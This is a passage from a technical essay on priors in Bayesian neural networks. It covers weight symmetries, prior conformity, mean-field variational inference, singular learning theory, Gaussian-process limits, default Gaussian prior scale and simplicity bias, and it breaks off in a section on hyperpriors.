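A weight has no fixed role in the network, which makes it harder to write down a prior that favours functions that generalise. Many different weight settings compute exactly the same function, so a weight can take almost any value without changing the predictions, as long as other weights change with it. People therefore have little basis for a belief about a single weight, and the training data often don't determine its value either.

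### Settings that compute the same function

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of ten units that use tanh, an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. The output layer adds up the units' contributions, and their order doesn't affect the sum. Two units can therefore swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the function the network computes. Ten units can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways.

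Reversing the sign of every weight into a unit, including its bias, and of every weight out of it also leaves the function unchanged, because tanh(−a) = −tanh(a) and the two changes cancel. With two choices for each of the 10 units, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs. Together with the 10! orderings of the units, this gives 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, settings of the weights that compute the same function. With 20 units the number is about 2.6 × 10²⁴.

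ReLU units lack the sign symmetry but have a rescaling symmetry. Multiplying all the weights into a unit by a positive number c, and dividing the weights out of it by c, doesn't change the network's output. For example, a unit with incoming weights of 0.3 and −2 and an outgoing weight of 1 is equivalent to one with incoming weights of 3 and −20 and an outgoing weight of 0.1. Since c can be any positive number, infinitely many weight settings compute the same function.

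The usual prior gives every weight an independent normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance. All 3.7 billion tanh settings then have the same prior density, and since they also have the same likelihood, they have the same posterior density. The exact posterior for a weight into the third unit is therefore identical to the one for the matching weight into the seventh, and both are symmetric around zero, however much data there are. The gardener in the earlier example could reasonably believe that fertiliser makes plants grow, but nobody can have a comparable belief about the third hidden unit, because before training nothing distinguishes it from the other nine.

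Jospin and colleagues note that the number of peaks in the posterior grows roughly factorially with the number of units, which makes the posterior hard to sample or approximate. One remedy is to require the biases in each layer to be in ascending order, so that only one ordering of the units is allowed. They warn that this may make training harder, because the freedom to swap units may help early exploration. It would also do little to help someone choose a prior, because they would need beliefs about units identified by the rank of their biases, such as the unit with the third-smallest bias.

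### Two weights and one slope

The smallest network with a rescaling symmetry has two weights and no nonlinearity:

f(x) = w₁w₂x.

Data can determine the slope β = w₁w₂, but neither weight by itself. The settings (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−10, −0.1) all give a slope of 1, as does every other point on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1. The likelihood is constant along this curve, so only the prior can make one point on it more probable than another. With standard normal priors, the prior density is proportional to exp(−(w₁² + w₂²)/2), which is about three times as high at (1, 1) as at (2, 0.5).

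Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, use this network to show how a normal prior affects a rescaling symmetry. The prior's penalty, ½(w₁² + w₂²), is at least |w₁w₂|, with equality when the weights are the same size. Among weights that give the same slope β = w₁w₂, the prior therefore favours balanced ones, which have the smallest penalty, |β|.

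In the one-weight network y = θx, the penalty for the same slope was β²/2. The two networks can represent the same functions, and each weight has the same standard normal prior, but the estimates differ. After one observation at x = 1 with y = 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, the MAP slope is 0.25 in the one-weight network and exactly 0 in the two-weight network. An N(0,1) prior chosen only to describe the size of the weights therefore also implies assumptions about the slope, which depend on how the network factors it.

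### Where the prior outlasts the data

The same problem appears in larger networks as directions in weight space about which the training data provide no information. To find them, start from a fitted setting θ̂ and collect all the training outputs in one vector, f(θ). Close to θ̂,

f(θ) ≈ f(θ̂) + J(θ − θ̂),

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per training output and one column per weight. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that weight. If the noise has variance σ² and each weight has the prior N(0, τ²), the log posterior of this linearised network is quadratic. The Laplace approximation is then a normal distribution whose precision matrix, the inverse of its covariance, is

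H = JᵀJ/σ² + I/τ².

Now take a direction v for which Jv = 0, so that a small step along v changes none of the training outputs. The data term vanishes, which leaves

Hv = v/τ², and therefore H⁻¹v = τ²v.

The posterior variance along v is τ², the same as the prior variance. The set of all such directions is called the null space of J. For a classifier, a different matrix replaces 1/σ², but the data term is still zero in the null space.

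If the classifier with 79,510 weights and ten outputs is trained on 1,000 images, J has 10,000 rows, so its null space contains at least 69,510 independent directions that leave the training outputs unchanged. Redundancy in the network can produce more such directions, even with a large dataset. Watanabe (2024) similarly observes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that, near the weights found by training a deep network, the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is generally far smaller than the number of weights.

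In the two-weight network at (1, 1), with n observations at x = 1 and σ² = τ² = 1, every row of J is (1, 1). The linearised posterior variance is 1/(2n + 1) in the direction that raises both weights equally, and 1 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other. After 100 observations, the variances are 0.005 and 1.

The linearisation is only approximate, because the settings that fit equally well lie on a curve and the null space is a straight line tangent to it. Moving one prior standard deviation along the line from (1, 1) leads to about (1.71, 0.29), where the slope has fallen from 1 to 0.5. If the posterior peaks at (1, 1), its exact second derivatives there give a variance of 0.5 along the line instead of 1, but this variance does not shrink with more data either. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, consider the Laplace approximation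 invalid for such models. In their tests on small networks, its prediction errors were at least ten times as large as those of the other methods they tried. The derivation is therefore more useful for explaining why the prior persists than for making predictions.

### Weights that look like the prior

Kobialka and colleagues extend the two-weight example to a hidden layer of M units:

f(x) = Σₘ w₁,ₘ w₂,ₘ x.

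The function is still a slope, but there are now 2M weights. The slope is the dot product of the incoming and outgoing weight vectors, so rotating both vectors together leaves it unchanged. With M = 1, a plot of the posterior for w₁ and w₂ looks like a butterfly, with one wing for each branch of the hyperbola. As M grows, the plot for any one unit's pair of weights becomes rounder and more like the prior, which Kobialka and colleagues call "prior conformity". If the data fix the slope at β, each weight has mean zero and a variance that tends to τ², and the covariance between the two weights of a unit is β/M.

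A network's weights can look like draws from the prior and still fit the data perfectly. Suppose M = 100, τ² = 1 and the data fix the slope at 1. The covariance within a pair is then only 0.01, so a plot of one pair would look almost the same as under the prior. Yet the slope has a standard deviation of 10 under the prior and is always 1 under the posterior. The data determine the sum of a hundred products, one from each pair, which plots of single weights or pairs cannot show. Any one product can vary widely as long as the others compensate.

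For ReLU networks, Kobialka and colleagues start from a small network that fits the data with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. A larger network can replace one of the small network's units with k copies and multiply the weights of copy m by √ρₘ, where the shares ρₘ sum to one. Each copy then contributes a share ρₘ of the original unit's output, and the copies' squared weights add up to the original total. With four equal shares, every weight is half its original size. Every way of dividing the unit has the same likelihood and the same prior density. Under some regularity assumptions, Kobialka and colleagues derive that the shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions. On average, the weights then shrink in proportion to 1/√k, and the covariances between copies shrink at least as fast as 1/k².

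This result describes only the neighbourhood of the solutions with the smallest weights. Kobialka and colleagues consider it plausible that much of the posterior lies there, but their linear example suggests otherwise for wide networks with a fixed prior variance. The density is highest at the smallest weights, but almost all the volume is elsewhere. With 100 units and a slope of 1, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 2, while the posterior average is close to 200 because each of the 200 weights has a variance of about 1.

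Their result about the balance between layers does not need that assumption. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights in any one layer doubles the output, so the likelihood responds in the same way to a change in the scale of any layer. Combining this fact with integration by parts over the posterior gives

E[‖W_l‖²]/τ² − d_l = the same value for every layer l,

where ‖W_l‖² is the sum of squared weights in layer l and d_l is the number of weights in it. Under the prior this value is zero. Data can therefore change the expected sums of squares, but only by the same amount in every layer. If τ² = 1 and two layers have 100 and 400 weights, a posterior average of 130 in one layer implies an average of 430 in the other. Even a layer's overall scale is thus not something one can learn about separately from the rest of the network.

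Kobialka and colleagues checked the theory with far more sampling than earlier studies had used. They drew 10 million samples from 10,000 independent Markov chains, using a dataset of 1,503 aerofoil measurements and a network with four hidden layers of 16 units. Weights in the middle layers had distributions close to their normal priors. The distributions for weights in the input and output layers often had several peaks or were much more concentrated, which Kobialka and colleagues attribute to biases that break the rescaling symmetry there. A much smaller network on the same data produced sharply separated, symmetric patterns.

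They also measured the average log probability that the combined predictions gave to test outputs. This score mostly levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains but kept rising slowly up to 10,000. They conclude that sampling is practical for Bayesian neural networks. This is encouraging, but the chains in these regression experiments started from already trained networks, so the result may show only that more chains of this kind add little. A sampler does not need to visit every equivalent peak, since they all give the same predictions, but it could still miss peaks that give different predictions.

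The theory is also limited mainly to fully connected ReLU networks, although experiments with convolutional and residual networks showed similar patterns. The Dirichlet result holds for one fixed assignment of copies to original units, whereas the full posterior includes all assignments. The results about shrinking weights and covariances assume that a limiting distribution exists, which Kobialka and colleagues expect but have not verified for particular networks.

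### Approximations that do ignore the data

Weight posteriors that stay close to their priors can also be a sign that an approximation has failed. Mean-field variational inference treats all weights as independent, so it cannot represent a posterior in which they compensate for each other. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) used this method to fit a network with 50 hidden tanh units to housing data. For 39 of the units, the posterior of the outgoing weight was concentrated near zero, and the posteriors of the incoming weights had returned to their priors.

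The variational objective can favor disconnecting a unit, because it equals the fit to the data minus a penalty for every weight whose distribution differs from the prior. Fixing a unit's one outgoing weight at zero adds a penalty for that weight, but it also disconnects the unit, so all the incoming weights can return to the prior without affecting the fit. The housing data had 13 inputs, so disconnecting a unit could remove at least 13 penalties.

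Trippe and Turner then generated data from networks drawn from the prior and started the fitting at the true weights. The method still switched off many units, though fewer as they increased the data from 5 to 100 points. With so few data, the correct posterior would be broad for most outgoing weights instead of concentrated near zero.

In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) prove that for networks with normal noise and an odd activation function such as tanh, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior as the width grows, even though the exact posterior's predictions do not. In an experiment with two training outputs, −1 and 1, networks more than about 1,000 units wide had mean predictions within about 0.01 of the prior mean.

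In the linear network, Coker and colleagues divide the sum over the M units by √M to keep the prior variance of the slope constant. If the weights are independent, the average slope depends only on their means, and an average slope of 1 requires the products of the means to add up to √M. Moving the means this far from zero adds a Kullback–Leibler penalty of at least √M, which is 10 for 100 units and 100 for 10,000. The possible gain from fitting the data does not grow with the width, so in a wide enough network the objective is higher if the weights stay near the prior. The exact posterior can fit the data through many tiny correlations between weights, but the mean-field approximation excludes these correlations.

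The theorem does not extend to ReLU networks, although Coker and colleagues give an example where these also underfit. Their bounds are too loose to be informative for networks of ordinary width. In *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022) found that the fit and the penalty balance in very wide two-layer networks only if the penalty is rescaled according to the ratio of observations to units. Rescaling can restore the influence of the data, but the objective then no longer targets the posterior for the stated prior.

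Kobialka and colleagues saw no sign that their sampled networks ignored the data. The weights were correlated in intricate ways, even in the larger networks. On CIFAR-10, a small residual network with 76,106 weights and standard normal priors reached 82.7 percent accuracy with sampling, compared with 71.3 percent for mean-field variational inference. A network may therefore still have learned from the data even if plots of its individual weights look like the prior. To tell whether it has, one has to check its predictions or the joint distribution of its weights.

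### Prediction without identifiable weights

Singular learning theory explains how a Bayesian average can predict well even though the data never determine the weights. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, which appeared earlier in the formula for the marginal likelihood. Murfet and colleagues explain λ in terms of volume. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of weight settings whose expected loss is within ε of the best possible. For small ε, V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor.

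In a regular model with d weights, the good settings form a small ellipsoid whose width in every direction is proportional to √ε, so λ = d/2. In the two-weight network with a true slope of 1, they form a strip around the hyperbola, and only the strip's width shrinks with ε, so λ is ½ instead of 1. A linear network with 100 hidden units has 200 weights, but the data impose only one condition on them, so λ is ½ instead of 100.

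The learning coefficient also determines the prediction error. By the product rule, the log loss on the next observation equals the increase in −log p(D) from adding that observation to the dataset. The leading term that depends on the model is λ log n, which increases by about λ/n. If the model can represent the true distribution, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from it to the posterior predictive is therefore about λ/n. With 1,000 observations, this is 0.0005 for the 100-unit linear network, whereas counting its weights would give 0.1. The redundant weights add almost nothing to the error, although their posterior stays wide.

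In a regular model, the MAP estimate and the posterior predictive have the same leading error, d/2n. In a singular model, the leading error is C/n for the MAP estimate and λ/n for the posterior predictive, and Murfet and colleagues note that C is generally larger than λ. This supports Wilson's emphasis on averaging over weights, since its advantage over a single setting persists in large datasets. In Murfet and colleagues' experiments on small networks, sampling only the weights of the last layers and keeping the rest at the MAP estimate was enough to improve predictions.

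The standard theory requires the model to depend smoothly on its weights, which excludes ReLU networks. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, cover the case where a smaller ReLU network generated the data. They prove an upper bound on −log p(D) for bounded or nonnegative inputs, in which the coefficient of log n is half the number of weights in the smaller network. If that network has ten inputs, five hidden units and one output, it has 61 weights and the coefficient is 30.5, however many layers or units the fitted network adds. But the assumption that a small network generated the data is strong, and very hard to check for photographs or text.

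These results describe the exact posterior in the limit of large datasets. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) develops a version for finite datasets, partly because the original theory's technical conditions are often hard to verify. Learning coefficients are also difficult to calculate. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), exact values exist for deep linear networks, but for many three-layer networks there are only upper bounds. Murfet and colleagues warn that a variational approximation may have a different coefficient from the exact posterior. *Math for AI safety* says it is an open question whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent finds.

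The λ/n formula also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so it does not cover the unfamiliar inputs for which the prior still matters.

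## What the default Gaussian prior assumes

Most Bayesian neural networks use the same prior. According to Fortuin, the usual choice is an independent normal (or Gaussian) distribution on every weight, with mean zero and a shared variance τ²:

p(θ) = Πᵢ N(θᵢ; 0, τ²).

τ is often 1. Chang (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, calls such priors "uninformed", but Fortuin rightly objects that the standard normal is not uninformative. Even if nobody has beliefs about any single weight, a million independent normal distributions together imply a good deal about the size of the weight vector and the functions the network computes.

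### Weight decay

MAP estimation with this prior amounts to training with weight decay, and the variance τ² sets the strength of the decay. The logarithm of the prior is

log p(θ) = −‖θ‖²/2τ² + constant,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Adding the log likelihood, flipping the sign and dividing by the number of training examples n gives the quantity to minimise,

L(θ) + ‖θ‖²/2nτ²,

where L is the average loss per example. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each step is

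θ ← (1 − η/nτ²) θ − η∇L(θ).

Every step shrinks all the weights by a small fraction and then moves them to reduce the loss. With 50,000 training images, a learning rate of 0.1 and τ = 1, the shrinkage is two parts in a million per step. With τ = 0.1, it is 200 parts in a million.

The derivation also works backwards, so a penalty of ½λ‖θ‖² implies a prior variance of 1/(nλ). A common setting for image classifiers is λ = 0.0005, which implies a prior standard deviation of 0.2 for n = 50,000 images. Engineers usually choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on held-out data, so the implied prior reflects that performance rather than anyone's beliefs about the weights.

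The normal prior is used mainly because it is convenient, which doesn't show that it describes good networks. Chang mentions its mathematical properties and the simple form of its logarithm. It also keeps the penalty in mean-field variational inference simple. If the prior on a weight is N(0,1) and the approximate posterior is N(μ, s²), the Kullback–Leibler divergence is ½(μ² + s² − 1) − log s, and the total penalty is the sum over weights.

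### Where the probability lies

The default Gaussian prior has its highest density at zero, so it pulls the MAP estimate towards zero, as weight decay does. It does not favour weights near zero in Bayesian averaging, which depends on probability mass, because in high dimensions almost none of the mass is near zero.

Suppose a network has d weights with standard normal priors. Each squared weight has mean 1 and variance 2, so ‖θ‖² has mean d and variance 2d. For a million weights, ‖θ‖² is about 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,414. The distance from zero, ‖θ‖, is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The probability that it is below 990 is less than one in 10⁴⁰.

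The Gaussian density at zero is e^500,000 times the density at distance 1,000, but the volume of a thin shell at distance r grows in proportion to r^(d−1). The probability of landing in a shell is proportional to this volume times the density, which falls as exp(−r²/2). That product peaks at r = √(d−1), and for large d the peak is extremely narrow. Chang calls the result a "soap-bubble".

So although the prior looks vague about each weight, it leaves almost no uncertainty about the overall size of the weights. Fortuin complains that this forces the posterior onto a thin spherical region that in most cases reflects no useful knowledge. "Forces" is a bit strong, because data can overcome the prior. Under the prior, the average squared weight is about 1, and the probability that it is 0.9 or less is roughly e^−2,680. For the posterior to favour weights that small, they would on average have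 to make the training data about e^2,680 times more probable. With 50,000 images, that is an improvement of 0.05 per image in log probability, which is possible. With 500 images, it would be 5.4 per image, more than twice the loss of a classifier that gives ten classes equal probability.

Any independent prior with a fixed variance and reasonably light tails behaves similarly, so the cause is the combination of independence and fixed variance rather than the normal shape. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) makes the general point that a prior can seem sensible for each parameter separately and still have strong joint effects, so one has to examine all the parameters together.

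Whether a length of 1,000 is a good assumption depends on the network. Because of the rescaling symmetry, weight vectors of different lengths can produce the same function. The length matters through its effect on the outputs.

### From weights to outputs

Take a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units and no biases,

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x),

and an input x of length 1. If all the weights have independent standard normal priors, each wⱼ·x is also standard normal. The ReLU sets half of these values to zero, so the mean square of a unit's output is ½. Multiplying by vⱼ, which has variance 1, leaves a variance of ½ per unit, and the 1,000 units together give

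Var f(x) = 1000 × 1 × ½ = 500.

The standard deviation of the output is 22.4. In a classifier with ten such outputs, the largest exceeds the second largest by 12 on average, and a gap of 12 gives the leading class a softmax probability above 0.9999. A network drawn from this prior therefore typically assigns nearly all the probability to one class before it is trained on any data.

If the output weights instead have variance 1/1000, f(x) has variance ½ and standard deviation 0.71. The average gap between the top two scores is then 0.38, which makes the leading class about one and a half times as probable as the next. Changing only the scale of this one layer therefore gives a far more reasonable starting point.

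The same N(0,1) prior would be harmless in a network with a single hidden unit, where the output's standard deviation is 0.71. That standard deviation rises to 71 with 10,000 hidden units in one layer, and to 500 with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Someone who sets τ = 1 because weights of that size seem ordinary is therefore making an assumption about confidence that depends on the network's width and depth.

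What the prior assumes about functions also depends on the activation function. Wilson and Izmailov prove that in a ReLU network without biases, the prior standard deviations of the layers affect only the scale of the output. If αᵢ is the standard deviation in layer i, a function drawn from the prior is α₁α₂…αₙ times a function drawn with every standard deviation set to 1. Three layers that each have a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore give the same distribution over functions as three layers with 0.01, 0.1 and 1. In sigmoid networks, MacKay found that changing the prior on the weights changes how quickly the functions vary with the input.

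### Infinitely wide networks

The example gives the spread of the output at one input. What the prior implies about generalisation depends on how the outputs at different inputs are related, and Neal found a way to calculate this for very wide networks. Write a network with M hidden units as

f(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ s(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

and give the output weights a variance of σ_v²/M, so that the total stays finite as M grows. Under the prior, the M terms in the sum are independent and have the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, the sum approaches a normal distribution. The same argument applies to the outputs at several inputs taken together.

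The limit is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Two things determine it completely: a mean function, which is zero here, and a kernel, which gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs x and x′. For Neal's network, the kernel is

k(x,x′) = σ_v² E[s(w·x + b) s(w·x′ + b)] + σ_c²,

where the average is over the prior for one hidden unit's weights and bias, and σ_c² is the variance of c. Two inputs have a high covariance if they tend to activate the same hidden units.

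For ReLU units without biases, the average has an exact formula. If σ_v² = 1 and the inputs have length 1 and an angle φ between them,

k(x,x′) = [sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ]/2π.

At φ = 0 this is ½, the variance found above for 1,000 units. We can also use the formula to compute the exact posterior of the infinite network. Suppose we observe y = 1 at x, with a noise variance of 0.1, and have no other data. The posterior mean at x′ is k(x,x′)/0.6, and the posterior variance, not counting the noise, is 0.5 − k(x,x′)²/0.6.

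| Angle between x and x′ | Prior covariance | Posterior mean at x′ | Posterior variance at x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 60° | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 90° | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

We can produce this table without holding a belief about any individual weight, but it still contains definite assumptions. An observation at x gives us some information about an input at right angles to x but none about the opposite input, −x, because no ReLU unit is active for both x and −x.

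Fortuin notes that the limit holds for any independent prior with finite variance. Output weights drawn from a uniform distribution would therefore give the same Gaussian process as normally distributed ones with the same variance. In a very wide network, the bell shape of the default prior on those weights hardly matters compared with its variance.

Later researchers extended the result to deep networks by letting every layer become infinitely wide. The kernel for layer ℓ comes from the kernel for the layer before:

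k_ℓ(x,x′) = σ_ℓ² E[s(z₁) s(z₂)] + σ_b,ℓ²,

where z₁ and z₂ are jointly normal, with the variances and covariance that the previous kernel gives for x and x′. Similar limits exist for convolutional and attention networks.

Repeating this step for each layer shows that outputs for different inputs become more correlated as depth increases. In a ReLU network without biases, two inputs at right angles have outputs with a correlation of 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.60 after three and 0.87 after ten. A function drawn from the prior of a deep network of this type therefore gives nearly the same output for all inputs of the same length. Changing the weight variances doesn't affect these correlations, because it only rescales the output.

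Real networks have layers of finite width, so their priors differ somewhat from the limit. Chang reports that with normal weights, the values in the first layer are normal but those in deeper layers have increasingly heavy tails, so extreme values are more common than under a Gaussian process.

MacKay had a more fundamental worry about the limit. Fortuin recounts, as do Wilson and Izmailov, that MacKay asked whether replacing finite networks with infinite ones throws the baby out with the bathwater. The kernel is fixed before any data arrive. If two photographs of the same dog have a low covariance under the kernel, observing one will reveal little about the other, however many dogs are in the training set. A finite network can learn a new measure of similarity by changing its hidden units during training so that both photographs activate the same ones. In Neal's limit, each hidden unit contributes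 so little to the output that the data have almost no effect on any one unit.

This is a good reason not to judge Bayesian neural networks by their infinite limits, although the limits are still useful for working out what a prior implies. Fortuin mentions a possible compromise in which only some layers become infinitely wide and the network can still learn features. Some researchers instead choose weight priors that imitate a Gaussian process they like.

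### Checking a prior by sampling from it

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt argue that a probability distribution becomes a prior only when someone pairs it with a likelihood. One of their examples is a survey of about 3,000 people, in which the most attractive parents had 8 percentage points more daughters than other parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A flat prior on the difference gives a 99.2 percent probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls. But the share of girls among births is very stable, and most known factors shift it by half a point or less. A normal prior with a standard deviation of half a point reduces the estimate from 8 points to 0.2. The flat prior would have worked well with the same survey if real differences of 5 points or more were common.

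Gelman and colleagues recommend asking of a prior, "Could this prior generate the type of data we expect to see?" In a second example, they consider a model in which the log odds of some outcome have a normal prior with a standard deviation above 3. This prior pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, even though its width makes it look cautious. The 1,000-unit network has the same problem more severely. If its output is the log odds, about 90 percent of the prior mass is on probabilities below 0.05 or above 0.95.

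Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, applied this kind of test to a realistic image classifier, a ResNet-20 (a 20-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers) on CIFAR-10 images. They drew weights from N(0,1) priors and averaged each resulting network's class probabilities over all the training images. The averages showed that each network put most of the probability on the same few classes for nearly every image. A network that gave different images different labels would have a fairly even average, however confident it was about each image.

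When Wenzel and colleagues also averaged over 100 sampled networks, the class probabilities were close to uniform. However, a prior can be balanced on average and still make a strong assumption. For example, a prior for a coin could give a probability of ½ to "always heads" and ½ to "always tails". Heads and tails would be equally likely on the first toss, but every later toss would have to match it. Similarly, the prior over networks treats all ten classes alike on average but assumes that most images belong to the same few classes. Wenzel and colleagues concluded that N(0,1) is a poor prior for this network, and their paper suggests that the prior contributes to the poor predictions of the untempered posterior.

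Wilson and Izmailov reply that the result is only an artefact of scale. When the scores are too large, the softmax function saturates and turns small relative differences between them into near certainty. They reproduced the behaviour in a similar network, though with a prior variance of 10 instead of 1. With a smaller variance, the sampled networks spread their probability over many classes. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a prior standard deviation of around 0.1 gave nearly the best predictions, and larger values still performed reasonably well. They also found that, even under the oversized prior, conditioning on some training images quickly corrected the scale.

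Other details in the two papers support them on scale. The standard weight-decay setting for their network corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.24. The ordinarily trained ResNet-20 that Wenzel and colleagues used for comparison had a penalty coefficient of 0.002. If this coefficient multiplies the sum of squared weights, the implied standard deviation is 0.07, and the Bayesian network's prior variance was 200 times as large as the ordinary network's implied variance.

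But scale cannot be the whole explanation. In a ReLU network without biases, reducing the prior variance multiplies all ten class scores by the same positive number, which makes a sampled network less confident but doesn't change which class scores highest for any image. ResNets have features that this argument doesn't cover, but Wenzel and colleagues got similar results with a prior that adjusts the variance in each layer to the number of inputs per unit. Wilson and Izmailov's own measurements also support this. Under the N(0,1) prior, their network's scores for two random CIFAR-10 images had an average correlation of about 0.9, so a class that scores well on one image will usually score well on another.

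Wilson and Izmailov consider the correlations more important than the scale, because the correlations continue to influence the posterior even with very large datasets. A sample that favours one class is therefore a poor reason to reject normal priors altogether, and less confident predictions in a sample from a rescaled prior are weak evidence that the prior is good. Evaluating the prior requires checking which inputs it treats as similar.

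### What the architecture contributes

As Wilson argued, a simple prior on the weights can imply a structured prior on functions because the architecture supplies the structure. One can test this with untrained networks, because any structure in their outputs must come from the architecture and the prior.

Wilson and Izmailov describe two earlier results of this kind. Ulyanov and colleagues used randomly initialized convolutional networks to remove noise from images and fill in missing regions, without training them on any other images. Zhang and colleagues passed CIFAR-10 images through an untrained convolutional network before giving them to a simple kernel classifier. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 54 to 71 percent. Adding a penalty on the squared weights, which corresponds to a narrower normal prior, gained only another 2 percentage points.

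They then measured prior correlations directly by drawing 100 settings of the weights of a small convolutional network and comparing its scores for 1,000 images of five handwritten digits. Pairs of images showing the same digit had higher correlations than pairs showing different digits, for prior standard deviations of 0.02, 0.1 and 1. This result is less impressive than it looks because two images of a zero share many pixels, so a plain linear model would probably show some of the same pattern.

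In a second experiment, Wilson and Izmailov altered CIFAR-10 photographs in 17 ways, such as blurring them or adding noise. They measured how quickly the scores for the altered and original versions became less correlated under the prior as the alterations grew stronger. For most alterations, the correlation fell more slowly in the convolutional network than in a linear model or a Gaussian process with a standard smooth kernel. The exceptions were snow, fog, brightness and colour saturation. The formula for p(θ) doesn't specify how the network should respond to any of these alterations, but before seeing any data, the network already treats a blurred photograph as similar to the original, which is usually correct.

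### A bias towards simple functions

A different line of research examines whether random weights favour simple functions. The smallest example is a single unit that outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise, where x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. As in the no-free-lunch example, there are four inputs and 16 labelling functions. With standard normal priors on w₁, w₂ and b, the two constant functions, "always 0" and "always 1", have a combined probability of 55 percent.

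Unlike a uniform prior over the 16 functions, this prior allows learning about unseen inputs, and it works well if the true function is simple. If the inputs (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) all have the label 0, the posterior probability that (1,1) also has the label 0 is 95 percent. But if the three labels are 0, 1 and 1, the posterior probability that the fourth is 1 is 100 percent. That prediction is wrong if the true rule is "exactly one of the inputs is 1", and no amount of data could correct it because a single unit cannot represent the rule. Adding a hidden layer removes this limitation but leaves open how strongly the prior still favors simple functions.

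*Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) describes how Valle-Pérez and colleagues studied this in larger networks by randomly sampling the weights of untrained networks. They found that simple Boolean functions, which map lists of zeros and ones to a single 0 or 1, came up far more often than complex ones. They argued that networks generalise well because real data also tend to have simple descriptions.

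That left open whether the preference for simplicity causes good generalisation or just accompanies it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* by varying the strength of the preference. Their networks had ten layers of 40 tanh units and took seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations and so allow 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The researchers measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs, and estimated each function's prior probability by drawing 100 million settings of the weights.

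With tanh units, increasing the standard deviation of the weights eventually makes the network chaotic, meaning that small changes in the input grow from layer to layer. Mingard and colleagues compared standard deviations of 1 and 8. In both cases, each simple function was much more probable than each complex one. Even at 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity, so the probability of each function has to halve to keep the total at each level of complexity the same. The prior was spread almost evenly over levels of complexity at a standard deviation of 1, while nearly all its mass was on complex functions at 8.

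They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance. Networks with a standard deviation of 1 made far fewer errors than those with a standard deviation of 8 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. The stronger bias at a standard deviation of 1 also had a drawback, because the learned functions were typically simpler than the target.

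In the networks Mingard and colleagues studied, the prior gives very different probabilities to functions that fit the training labels equally well. This bears on Gelada and Buckman's suspicion that normal priors give similar probability to good and bad functions. Mingard and colleagues also found that the Bayesian posterior predicted the main trends in what gradient descent learned, which suggests that the bias toward some functions comes largely from the architecture and the prior, not from the training method.

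In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the published version of the study, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) go further and say that the bias exactly counteracts the growth in the number of complex functions. It is hard to say whether the match is as exact for photographs or text, because nobody can list all the functions on such inputs or sample enough networks to estimate their probabilities.

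The results also show that people still have to choose a scale after choosing an architecture. Tanh networks generalised well or poorly depending on whether the standard deviation was 1 or 8. For ReLU networks, the bias barely changed with the standard deviation. This fits Wilson and Izmailov's proof that the scale mostly affects the size of the output, because the label depends only on the output's sign. But the size of the output still determines how confident the network is. Mingard and colleagues counted wrong labels and did not test whether the predicted probabilities were calibrated, so a ReLU network could pass their test with a prior that makes it far too confident.

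## Choosing a weight prior with little insight

In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, whether tanh networks generalised depended on a single number, the standard deviation of the weights. Someone with no view about individual weights can give that number its own distribution or learn it from data instead of setting it by hand. They can learn other features of the prior in the same way.

### A prior on the scale

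A hyperprior is a prior on a parameter of the prior. Suppose all d weights have the prior N(0, v) and the shared variance v is unknown, with a density proportional to v⁻³ exp(−2/v). Averaging over v gives

p(θ) = ∫ N(θ; 0, vI) p(v) dv ∝ (1 + ‖θ‖²/4)^(−(4+d)/2),

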